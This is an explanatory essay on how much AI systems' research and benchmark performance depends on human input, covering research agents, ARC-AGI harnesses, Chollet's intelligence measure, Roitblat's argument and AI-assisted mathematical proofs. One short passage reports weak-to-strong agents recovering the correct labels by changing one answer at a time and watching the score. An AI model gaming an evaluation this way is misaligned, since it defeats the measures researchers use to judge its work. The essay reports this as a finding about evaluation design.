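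Human guidance gave mixed results. In the first study, the agents progressed much faster when each started from a different broad direction, because otherwise they soon converged on the same few ideas. More detailed instructions about how to work slowed their progress. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from the human researchers' ideas, and these did no better than runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The agents in both kinds of run had read the same human-written research. Broad directions may have helped mainly by adding variety, though Chen and colleagues found no link between the variety of ideas and progress.

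The score people specified did not capture everything they wanted. Some of the weak-to-strong agents worked out the correct labels by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. The best method carried over to new mathematics and coding data, but when Wen and colleagues tried another of the top methods on a production model, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise. They conclude that the main bottleneck is shifting from having and testing ideas to designing good evaluations. People still had to supply the research question and the score, although the agents did most of the work in between.

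### Judging which research is worth doing

An agent that chose its own questions would need to recognise good ones. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested part of this ability by asking models which of two AI safety proposals was better. A model had written all the proposals, and experienced researchers had scored them. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

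With so few pairs, a score of 60% is hard to distinguish from guessing. Random guessing would match 46 pairs on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.8, and Fable 5 matched about 55. Almost all the models tested scored within two standard deviations of chance. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance even though they were among the best models on general tests of agents, so skill at carrying out tasks does not seem to guarantee a good score on this test.

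The human figure of 77% describes agreement on relatively clear cases. Researchers initially agreed on only 53% of their preferences. Baig and colleagues then had them discuss their disagreements, and kept only confident judgments with a clear difference in score. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the test measures whether a model shares researchers' preferences, and those preferences may not predict what will work. Wen and colleagues report that their agents succeeded in many directions they had expected to fail.

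*IdeaTaste* (2026) had AI agents read a field's literature up to 2025 and write more than 90,000 research proposals, then compared these with papers published in the same field in 2026. The agents were better at finding directions that researchers went on to pursue than at turning them into concrete approaches. In a blind review, experts rated the proposals furthest behind the human papers on chance of success, and ideas that appeared in no human paper did worst. The comparison probably favours people somewhat, because researchers tend not to publish projects that fail.

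Models may be able to learn this kind of judgment. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes a model that learned from citations to predict which papers would have more impact. Its predictions held up for later years and for fields it had not trained on. A second model, trained with those predictions as a reward, proposed ideas that were rated above those of strong language models. But scientists cite work they find useful, so the citations are in effect millions of human labels.

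### What people still do inside AI companies

AI companies now publish some figures on the share of their research that models do. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research and development AI performs. Anthropic says that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), though this figure depends heavily on what counts as leading.

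AP (2026) reported in November that an outside group had found Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. The pace alone does not show how much of the change came from AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined that question with access to internal information, but before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

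OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents at the company ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human work. This measures running time, so it does not mean that agents contributed three times as much as people. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. By November, agents were completing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). They did well at checking training runs but failed about 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs trained models.

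OpenAI says that people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning makes up a minimal share of the text OpenAI's agents produce. That share is a poor measure of who controls the research, though, because a decision to drop a project takes one sentence, while its code may take thousands of lines.

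## Measuring how much of a skill comes from its developers

An ordinary test score doesn't show how much of an AI system's ability came from people, and neither do running time or shares of text. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that developers can give a system any level of skill at a task if nothing limits the knowledge they build in or the data they train it on. Its score then doesn't show how well it generalises. Chollet proposed a formula that would correct for both built-in knowledge and training data, and a set of puzzles meant to do the same in practice.

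### Bought skill

Stockfish's developers built expert chess knowledge into the program, while AlphaZero trained on millions of its own games. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it with abilities that also work on other things. A program, however, may have become good at chess in a way that is useless for anything else.

Chollet uses this difference to answer an old complaint, known as the AI effect, that people stop calling an achievement intelligent as soon as a machine does it. On this view, the researchers who wrote a chess program showed intelligence, and the program is a product of it. That seems right for hand-built programs but is less convincing for AlphaZero, because nobody at DeepMind could have written down what its network learned about evaluating positions.

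Chollet does not object to skill that comes from developers' built-in knowledge or large amounts of training data when people only need the system to do the task exactly as specified. A bank that needs digits read can judge LeNet-5 by its error rate. But the error rate is a poor guide when a system has to cope with situations its developers did not plan for.

### The formula

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In slightly simplified notation, the measure is

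$$I = \operatorname*{avg}_{T}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} p_C\,\frac{G_{T,C}}{P_T + E_{T,C}}\right]$$

- $T$ is a task, and the average runs over all the tasks in some chosen range. $\omega_T$ is the value that someone places on being good at task $T$.
- $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that the system has to reach.
- $C$ is a curriculum, meaning one possible course of training that gets the system to that level, and $p_C$ is its probability.
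- $G$ is the generalisation difficulty, or how far the test goes beyond the training.
- $P$ stands for priors, the part of the solution that the system contained before training.
- $E$ stands for experience, the useful information that training supplied.

The last three are shares of the information in a solution. Let $H(x)$ be the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces $x$, and let $H(x \mid y)$ be the length when the program can use $y$ for free. If $S$ is the shortest program that reaches the required skill on the test, $R$ the shortest one that does as well as possible on the training examples, $M_0$ the system before training, and $M_t$ and $d_t$ the system and its data at step $t$, then

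$$G = \frac{H(S \mid R, M_0)}{H(S)}, \qquad P = \frac{H(S) - H(S \mid M_0)}{H(S)}, \qquad E = \frac{1}{H(S)}\sum_t \big[H(S \mid M_t) - H(S \mid M_t, d_t)\big]$$

If the simplest program that handles the training examples also passes the test, $G$ is zero and the system earns nothing for passing.

Suppose two programs both score 90% on the same set of puzzles, and the shortest solution is 1,000 bits long. Program A's developers wrote in 800 of those bits, in the form of ready-made operations that the puzzles call for. Program B's developers wrote in 100, covering little more than shapes and symmetry. The simplest solution to the training puzzles, together with what each program started with, leaves 100 bits missing for A and 600 for B. With one task, one curriculum and $\omega = 1$, the measure gives:

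| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Skill, $\theta$ | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Priors, $P$ | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Experience, $E$ | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Generalisation difficulty, $G$ | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| $\theta G / (P + E)$ | 0.09 | 0.54 |

B comes out six times as intelligent, although a customer who wants puzzles solved would have no reason to prefer it. The denominators happen to be equal here because B's extra experience equals the priors it lacked. If B learned more slowly, because it kept forgetting what it had learned and needed the same information three times, $E$ would rise to 2.7 and the result would fall to about 0.19.

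Nobody can compute these quantities exactly. Proving that a program is the shortest one with a given output requires ruling out every shorter program, and no general method can tell which of those will eventually stop. Compression software gives an upper limit on $H$, but the formula uses differences between lengths, and the difference between two upper limits can be too high or too low. Language models make the measurement even harder. If $M_0$ is the pretrained model, everything it learned from the web counts as a prior, and nobody knows how to tell how many bits of one puzzle's solution its hundreds of billions of parameters contain. Somebody also has to choose the range of tasks and the weights $\omega_T$, just as somebody had to decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid one missed illness.

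### Developer-aware generalization

LeNet-5's test digits were not in its training data, but its developers knew what kind of image to expect and designed the network for it. Chollet sets a stricter standard, developer-aware generalization, which means handling situations that neither the system nor its developers had encountered before. The formula for $G$ includes $M_0$ because whatever the developers foresaw and built in makes the test easier for their system, so the system gets less credit for passing.

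A test of this kind has to be kept secret from the developers as well as from the model. It also has to limit priors and experience, since it can't measure them. Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) to meet all three requirements. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, at most 30 cells on a side. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist and a sense of basic geometry. People also have this knowledge, through evolution, which makes the comparison between people and machines fairer. Because each puzzle has only a few examples, experience has little room to help. Official scores come from puzzles that developers have never seen.

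Developers still found ways to supply some of the skill themselves. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by trying out combinations of hand-written operations, much like Program A. Training data alone helped little. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that developers made language models more than 10,000 times larger between 2020 and early 2024, but the best scores stayed around 34%. Competitors then raised the best score to 55.5% in 2024. The main advance that year was test-time training, in which a system adjusts its parameters to the examples in each puzzle before answering. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 made further progress around the same time.

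The foundation replaced the puzzles with harder ones, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. They take people about 300 seconds each, ten times as long as the originals. The winning team that year scored 24% with a small model that had practised on synthetic puzzles. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, a program with no neural network and no training. It searches for short programs that explain the examples, guided by hand-written detectors for core knowledge. It solved 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles, using 30 seconds of ordinary computing on each. That is close to the third-best result in the 2025 competition, though on a different set of puzzles. AlexNot's knowledge was written by hand and the third-best system learned most of its own, yet their scores are roughly equal, so scores alone do not show how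 much of a system's knowledge came from its developers.

Keeping the test puzzles secret turned out to protect less than expected, because a developer can have a model invent puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of these, any hidden puzzle is likely to resemble something the model has practised. *ARC-AGI-3* says the foundation believes this happened with the leading models, by accident or on purpose. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3, while working on a puzzle given as plain numbers, referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC uses those colours for those numbers, but the prompt had mentioned neither the colours nor ARC. This shows fairly clearly that the model had seen ARC data, though not how much of its score came from that.

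### Games without instructions

The foundation released ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026. The puzzles are now small video games, and nobody tells the player the rules or the aim.

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions don't help. Each game has at least six levels. The first is a deliberately easy, wordless tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers left out numbers, letters, pictures of real things and conventions such as green for "go".

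Two checks on the games target developers' shortcuts. The designers ran programs that pressed keys at random for up to a million steps, to make sure that nobody could get past the tutorial level by luck. They also looked for games that were too similar. If one program could solve two games and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined, the games were probably not different enough. This test is a rough, computable measure related to Chollet's $H$, since two games with a short joint solution share most of their information.

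The score, called relative human action efficiency, depends on how many actions the player uses. About 500 members of the public played the games first, and the baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. A player who finishes a level without exceeding the baseline gets full marks for it, and one who uses more actions loses marks. Beating the baseline on one level doesn't make up for a poor result on another. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking and calls to software tools don't affect the score.

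ARC Prize (2026) announced at the launch that "Humans score 100%". People can solve every game, but a typical person doesn't solve all of them, and the baseline for each level leaves out those who gave up on it. OpenAI later estimated from the foundation's records that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

### The rule about harnesses

To play a game, a language model needs a harness, the software that feeds it inputs, keeps its memory and carries out its actions. A harness can also contain a good deal of the intelligence of the people who wrote it. The Decoder reported a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with a harness from Duke University on a game already known to developers. The same model and harness scored 0% on another game.

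The foundation therefore keeps software prepared for the test off its official leaderboard, where every model plays through the same plain harness. Other harnesses go on a separate page, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where the ARC-AGI-3 scores come from 25 public games and developers reported nearly all of them themselves. One entry, the foundation's own "Human Intelligence Harness", scored 95.3%. Its full description is "Maximum human intelligence built into an agent harness". The foundation presumably added it to show that a high score on public games can have little to do with the model.

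Entrants in the foundation's annual competition may write whatever software they like, because the competition has other safeguards. They submit their systems to Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests, which runs them on hidden games. ARC Prize allows no internet access during the run, which rules out the big commercial models, and winners have to publish their code.

### From under 1% to 100%

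At launch, the best commercial models scored well under 1%. The next versions did little better. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes the foundation's study of 160 games played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both still scored below 1%.

In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, and the company was puzzled that a model which had solved open problems in mathematics did so badly at simple games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the trouble to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model still had access to its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the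 oldest part.

OpenAI turned on two settings it already used in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from move to move. The other, compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting off its beginning. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI ran these tests itself, but a separate test by the foundation soon showed an even larger effect.

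That test came in September, in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. At the highest level of reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with a "provider adapter", which keeps the hidden reasoning and uses compaction. The games were "semi-private", meaning that ARC Prize doesn't publish them but uses them to test commercial models. With the adapter, effort made almost no difference. The model scored 99.9% at a lower level and 96.7% with reasoning effort set to "none".

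With the adapter and at the highest effort, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games, but it now says that Astra has passed human level in efficiency. However, the run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, while human testers received roughly $13 per game before bonuses.

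The foundation announced its 2026 results on 4 December. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives these scores for ARC-AGI-3:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The ranking of the models depends on the harness. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points when both must rely on notes. Gemini nearly matches some models when it can keep its reasoning, but a buyer who saw only the standard column would rank it far behind them.

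On Kaggle, Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. Four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, led by Yi-Chia Chen with 91.25%. The previous year's top score was 24%. Faisal mentions a 76-million-parameter model, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. The previous year's winning model had about 50 times as many parameters.

### Memory and prepared software

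Keeping a model's own reasoning gives it no information about the games. OpenAI built the two settings for long conversations and programming jobs, and they would work the same way on unrelated tasks. So when Astra goes from 62.7% to 98.6%, the extra 36 points don't come from anything people knew about ARC-AGI-3. The plain harness was preventing the model from using an ability it already had. Human testers could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, so the comparison seems less fair when the model can't.

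ARC Prize defends the standard harness because it gives every company's model the same conditions, and because the foundation thinks a truly general system should be able to decide for itself what to write down. That ability is reasonable to test, but it means the harness tests note-taking as well as learning unfamiliar games. The foundation now publishes both scores.

Prepared software is different, because it can contain a method for solving the problem. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, built a harness called Schema that makes a model proceed like a physicist. The model has to identify the objects on the screen, write the game's rules as a program, test the program against everything that has happened so far, and plan its moves inside it. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Schema scored 95.35% on the public games. Together with OpenAI's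 results, this gives three scores for one model on one set of games:

| GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games | Score |
|---|---|
| Standard harness | 13.3% |
| Reasoning kept, with compaction | 38.3% |
| Schema | 95.35% |

Memory accounts for 25 points and Schema for another 57. The second figure is somewhat high, because Zeng and colleagues ran Sol again at a higher effort on every game where it had scored below 80 and kept the better result. Still, most of the difference between a poor score and an excellent one in July seems to have come from a method that people devised. Schema contains no rules for any particular game, and its advice to form and test hypotheses is useful almost anywhere. But its developers knew that the games ran on fixed rules that a short program could describe, which a player is supposed to find out.

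Some software was much more specific. ARC Prize (2026) describes the best Kaggle entries at the end of June. The second-placed team had written rules that made exploratory clicks favour small, button-like shapes in rare colours. Those rules came from the developers' knowledge of how people design games. Tufa Labs, which was in first place then and later, reported that its handmade tools hurt its model, which did better when it wrote its own code as it went along. The third-placed entry had many optional components, and its best run used none of them.

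By December, at least one leading Kaggle system relied mostly on general methods. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that try a few actions at a time. They record confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files that outlast the model's limited context. The system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3 with a single graphics card and nine hours. It did not train on the test games, though one submission switched after six hours to a version of the model with extra reinforcement learning. Frieder credits the result to a combination of many design and training choices.

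The most widely quoted comparison is also the hardest to interpret. NVIDIA reported that its agent system AVO, running Claude Opus 5, completed all 183 levels of the public games with a score of 100%. The foundation had measured about 30% for Opus 5 without AVO. NVIDIA warns against attributing the 70-point difference to AVO, because the two runs used different reasoning settings and testing methods. AVO includes a persistent memory and a supervisor that steps in when the agent gets stuck. NVIDIA first used it to speed up code for graphics chips, so the core of the system can't have been designed around these games. However, the part that connects AVO to the games borrowed ideas from VISTA, another team's harness for the same test. The result therefore reflects general memory, general supervision and some preparation for ARC-AGI-3, and nobody has measured how much each contributed.

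Astra's results suggest that this kind of help may not matter for long. Two months after Schema, Astra reached nearly the same score on unpublished games with memory alone. It invented a compact notation for objects, rules and planned moves. When the foundation gave it a place to run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game, then added programs for combat and for predicting guards' movements. By September, Astra was working this way without the instructions that people had to give a model in July.

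Or perhaps developers had moved the help from the harness into the training. The public games had been available since March, many accounts of how to beat them had been published, and a company could have trained a model on thousands of similar games of its own. No evidence has emerged that OpenAI did so. But the foundation believes something similar happened with the earlier puzzles, and hiding the test games does not prevent it. Comparing harnesses can reveal what people put into the software around a model, but not what they put into its parameters. Chollet's formula would count both, if anyone could compute it. For now, a near-perfect score shows that the model can learn games like these quickly, but, as Roitblat would stress, it doesn't show how the model acquired that ability.

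### Who chose the goal

ARC-AGI-3 gives players no instructions, but people still set its goals. A designer at the foundation's game studio decided what would count as winning each level, and others reviewed the idea before anyone built it. The player has to work out how to win, helped by an easy first level and by the game moving on to the next level when the player succeeds. People also decided that the games would have fixed rules and require only core knowledge, and that the score would count actions but not computing. If the score had been points per dollar, the human testers would have beaten Astra comfortably.

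This is a real step beyond LeNet-5, or even a language model with a prompt, because the system has to infer the goal from what happens. But the foundation's term for this, "goal-setting", suggests a bigger step. The system only has to guess what a game designer had in mind, whereas Roitblat expects a general intelligence to decide that a problem is worth solving. The foundation never said that beating the test would prove general intelligence, and it does not say so about Astra. It describes the games as tightly limited, without the open-endedness of the real world.

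According to Faisal, the foundation hopes to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require new ideas and not just the use of known ones. Such a test will be awkward to score. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 knew how to win every game, so they could write a program that recognised a win. They can't list the right answers to a task that calls for an idea nobody has had. They could use problems where a solution is easy to check once found, as with a mathematical proof, or ask experts whether an idea is new and any good.

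## Does dependence on human inputs limit generality?

A model that learns a game without instructions still pursues a goal that somebody else chose. Roitblat thinks current AI in general depends on people in this way. In his view, people do the hard part of every problem and the model only finishes it, so such a system can't be generally intelligent.

### Roitblat's argument

The argument has five steps:

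1. A general intelligence can handle every kind of problem that people can. It can also do all the work involved, from noticing a problem and formulating it to solving it and checking the solution.
2. In current AI systems, people formulate the problem, choose how to represent it and decide what counts as success.
3. The model only adjusts its parameters within that arrangement.
4. Formulating problems is something people can do, so a general intelligence would have to do it too.
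5. Current models are therefore not generally intelligent. They also can't be autonomous or escape human control.

Roitblat calls the human part of the work "anthropogenic debt". To eliminate this debt, a model would have to create its own representations of problems and its own ways of evaluating solutions. Until then, humans do most of the work and the model completes only a small final part.

The seventeen human contributions on Roitblat's list fall into five groups:

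| What people decide | Entries on the list |
|---|---|
| What the system works on | selection of problems, training task, prompt |
| How to score it | measures of training progress, human feedback, rules for applying that feedback |
| The form of the model | number of layers, types of layers, connection patterns, activation functions, number of attention heads, context size, representations of words as tokens and vectors |
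| What it learns from | training data |
| How to train and run it | training regimen for each layer, optimisation method, temperature and similar settings |

An activation function turns a unit's summed inputs into its output, and the temperature sets how randomly the model picks among likely words. The list slightly understates the machine's contribution, since training also learns the vectors that represent words. Programs also do part of the work in several other entries by searching for architectures, writing rewards and comparing answers, though people still set the goals for that work.

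Steps 1 to 4 show at most that current models do not formulate problems. Roitblat's conclusion that they cannot depends on the further premise that a model can't do for itself what people have so far done for it. Roitblat leaves open whether a future machine could formulate problems, but says it would take inventions nobody has made yet. The case for the further premise rests mostly on how little parameter adjustment can achieve, and on a class of problems that seem to require insight.

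### Lovelace and Turing

Ada Lovelace made a similar point in 1843, in notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. Lovelace wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything", but that it could do whatever people knew how to order it to do.

Alan Turing replied in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He wrote that machines often surprised him, and that people forget that knowing a fact is different from seeing everything that follows from it. He also asked who could be certain that their own original work was not just the growth of a seed planted by teachers. He proposed building a machine that would learn as a child does, and expected its teacher to know very little about what went on inside it.

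Learning machines weaken Lovelace's objection. The Analytical Engine would have carried out procedures that a person had worked out in full, but nobody worked out the procedure that AlphaZero uses to evaluate a chess position. Roitblat applies Lovelace's argument to the learning process instead, since people no longer write the procedure but do set up the learning that produces it.

### What parameter adjustment can produce

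Step 3 is a fair description of training, but a simple procedure can produce something complicated. In evolution, organisms reproduce with small variations, and some variants leave more descendants than others. Nothing in this process resembles thinking, yet it produced the human brain. DeepSeek's R1-Zero likewise earned rewards only for correct answers and proper formatting, and it learned to check its own work.

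Roitblat adds that adjusting parameters improves a solution bit by bit, so it can't solve a problem that requires a new way of seeing it. That may be true of training, but a trained model usually works on a user's problem without changing its parameters. It writes out steps, switches approaches, and writes and runs programs. This also answers Kriuk's complaint that a language model can't turn into a decision tree, because the model can write the few lines of code that build the tree and then use the result.

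Roitblat's best reply is that the complexity comes from the training text. People have recast many kinds of problem as a single task, "paraphrasing training text", and a model can solve a problem only if the text contains a suitable pattern. Whether this is true depends on how far a paraphrase may depart from the original. If it must stay close, the claim is false, because models have proved theorems that nobody had proved before. If it may combine any number of known steps in a new order, then much of human mathematics is also paraphrase, and it is hard to say what limit the claim places on models.

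### What people inherit

A large inheritance does not rule out general intelligence, since people have general intelligence and inherit a great deal from both evolution and culture. Marcus's objection that AlphaZero was not a blank slate applies at least as well to a newborn child.

Roitblat could answer that humanity as a whole had no outside help, since people invented counting and writing without being given the representations. This is true, but it sets a standard for the species that no individual meets, because no one person has covered the whole range of problems that people have worked on. Even Archimedes falls short in the story Roitblat tells. Hiero II, the king of Syracuse, suspected that a crown he had commissioned contained less gold than it should, and he gave the problem to Archimedes. Archimedes realised that the water the crown displaced would give its volume, and so its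 density. Hardly anyone would call his intelligence narrow because it was the king who noticed the problem.

Ordinary people reformulate small problems all the time. In a 1931 experiment, the psychologist Norman Maier asked people to tie together two strings that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to reach both at once. The room also contained a table, a wrench, a screwdriver and a lighter. One solution is to tie the screwdriver to one string, set it swinging and catch it while holding the other string. The solver has to realize, without being told, that a screwdriver can be a pendulum weight. A general intelligence needs this ability, and researchers can test a model for it directly. The fact that people chose the model's layers is not evidence for or against the model having it.

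### What a test score can show

Roitblat doubts that test results can settle the question. A passing score doesn't show whether the test taker knew the subject or only "knew the answer key". Inferring general intelligence from a good score commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent, because general intelligence would produce that score, but something else might too.

One of Roitblat's examples is a test of common sense. In "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", the word "they" means the councilmen. If "advocated" replaces "feared", "they" means the demonstrators. A model might work out the right meaning by learning that "advocated" tends to occur near "demonstrators", although the test's designers thought that this required common sense.

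The philosopher Ned Block, whom Roitblat cites, described the extreme case in 1981. Programmers write down every sensible conversation of a certain length, and a machine looks up its replies in the list. The machine talks like a person, but all the intelligence belongs to the programmers. The example is logically unanswerable, but it can't explain how any real system works, because a conversation of 100 words with ten sensible choices for each word already has 10¹⁰⁰ versions, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

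Evidence can also support a conclusion without proving it. Let $G$ mean that a model used a general method and $S$ that it succeeded. Bayes' rule says

$$\frac{P(G \mid S)}{P(\text{not } G \mid S)} = \frac{P(G)}{P(\text{not } G)} \times \frac{P(S \mid G)}{P(S \mid \text{not } G)}$$

Suppose someone starts out 10% confident that a model is general ($G$), which is odds of 1 to 9. If the test questions have leaked, a model that has memorised them passes as often as a general one, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and a pass leaves the odds unchanged. If the questions are new and a general model is ten times as likely to pass as one that isn't, a pass raises the odds to 10 to 9, or about 53%.

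Roitblat's objection therefore applies much more strongly to leaked benchmarks than to tests that memorising can't pass. He recommends careful experiments like those researchers used in the 1980s to find out whether an animal had learned a concept or only a set of associations. With an open problem in mathematics, a model at least can't have memorised the answer, because no one knows it yet.

### Insight problems

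Roitblat's main example of an insight problem is the mutilated chessboard, which has two corners missing. Trying one arrangement of dominoes after another gives no sign of progress, but counting the squares of each colour shows at once that dominoes cannot cover the board. Roitblat borrows a comparison from Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon, who likened such problems to searching for a diamond in a huge dark room, where it may be better to look for the light switch than to keep groping along the floor.

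An insight can leave a related problem unsolved. The colour argument proves that dominoes can't cover a chessboard missing two squares of the same colour, but it doesn't prove that they can cover one missing two squares of different colours. They always can, but the proof needs another idea. A closed path can visit all 64 squares once by moving between neighbouring squares, so the colours alternate along it. Removing one square of each colour leaves one or two stretches of path, each beginning and ending on different colours. Each stretch therefore has an even number of squares, and dominoes can cover it end to end.

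Programs also don't have to find the same insight that people did. *Clausal Proofs of Mutilated Chessboards* (Heule, Kiesl and Biere, 2019), which Roitblat cites, solves the original puzzle with another short argument that is much easier for a computer to work out.

Roitblat predicted in 2025 that current models could not solve "insight problems for which there is no known answer". Work in mathematics tested this prediction within about a year.

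### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for a proof that smooth flows in three dimensions always stay smooth, or for a counterexample, which could include a smooth outside force. In September 2026 OpenAI published a counterexample of this kind, with a computer-checked proof. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours.

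The human contribution is in dispute. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on the version with an outside force. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up their approach after hearing about the unpublished work. Few others were pursuing that version, and Buckmaster doubts that a model would arrive at it in a few days from the problem statement alone. OpenAI denies having seen the work and says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool in the preceding two months could not have influenced its model. If Buckmaster is right, people made the valuable choice of which approach to pursue, but the agents still had to find the proof.

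Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger result in November. Their counterexample needs no outside force. They relied heavily on AI for it, so the work clearly involved two experts as well as AI.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On the same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeta function

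$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots$$

The sum converges when the real part of $s$ is above 1, and the function has a standard extension to other complex numbers. The hypothesis is that every zero of the function has real part 1/2, apart from those at −2, −4, −6 and so on. If true, it would give the tightest possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

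Alpöge published the proof as about 17 million lines of code in the formal language Lean, rather than as an ordinary paper. Volunteers compiled it and ran several independent checkers, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof is correct.

The best evidence of who did what is a note by Alpöge, much of which Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov used to count the solutions of equations in finite number systems. Stepanov built a polynomial that is zero at every solution, with high multiplicity, in the way that $(x-2)^3$ is zero three times over at $x = 2$. A polynomial of degree $d$ has at most $d$ zeros, counted with multiplicity. If there are $N$ solutions and each has multiplicity $m$, then

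$$N m \le d, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N \le \frac{d}{m}$$

For example, a polynomial of degree 600 with multiplicity 20 at each solution allows at most 30 solutions. But multiplicity depends on derivatives, and there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number.

Alpöge writes that he planned to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and that he guided the project to the right counterpart in the real problem. Those ideas led him and Claude to consider chains of theta lifts, which carry highly symmetric functions from one mathematical setting to another. Each lift would imitate one unit of multiplicity. Claude then suggested using a chain of about $\sqrt{X}$ lifts for a sum over the primes up to $X$, or about 1,000 lifts when $X$ is a million. Alpöge expected this to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and says that Claude far outpaced him near the end.

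*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) attributes the whole idea of the chain to Claude. The passage in the note is less definite and credits Claude specifically with the length. It seems clear that an expert chose the direction and the model did most of the later work, since Alpöge admits that he has not mastered large parts of the argument. He works for the company that makes Claude, so he may give it generous credit. In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (Persiflage, 2026), a number theorist and blogger can't say how much of Alpöge's success reflects skill with AI and how much reflects better models and more computation, but assumes "surely some of both".

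Such guidance isn't always necessary. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* notes that this proof, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have required its human guide's expertise. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, repeats a comparison between the proof and the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

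### The exponent of matrix multiplication

Multiplying two $n$-by-$n$ tables of numbers by the school method takes about $n^3$ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 tables with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method recursively to larger tables lowers the exponent from 3 to $\log_2 7 \approx 2.81$. Decades of work lowered it further to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the limit to be 2.

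Andreas Maier reported in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that OpenAI released an AI-generated proof in November 2026 that the exponent is exactly 9/4. Doubling the rows and columns of very large matrices therefore multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 8 for the school method. The proof includes a faster method and an argument that no method can do better.

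OpenAI's author credits give little information about what people contributed. According to Quanta Magazine, the company had listed no human authors on the results it posted after May, and a spokesperson said that one such paper was the work of "everyone at OpenAI". But people are very unlikely to have supplied the answer in advance, because so many expected a different one.

### Was it insight?

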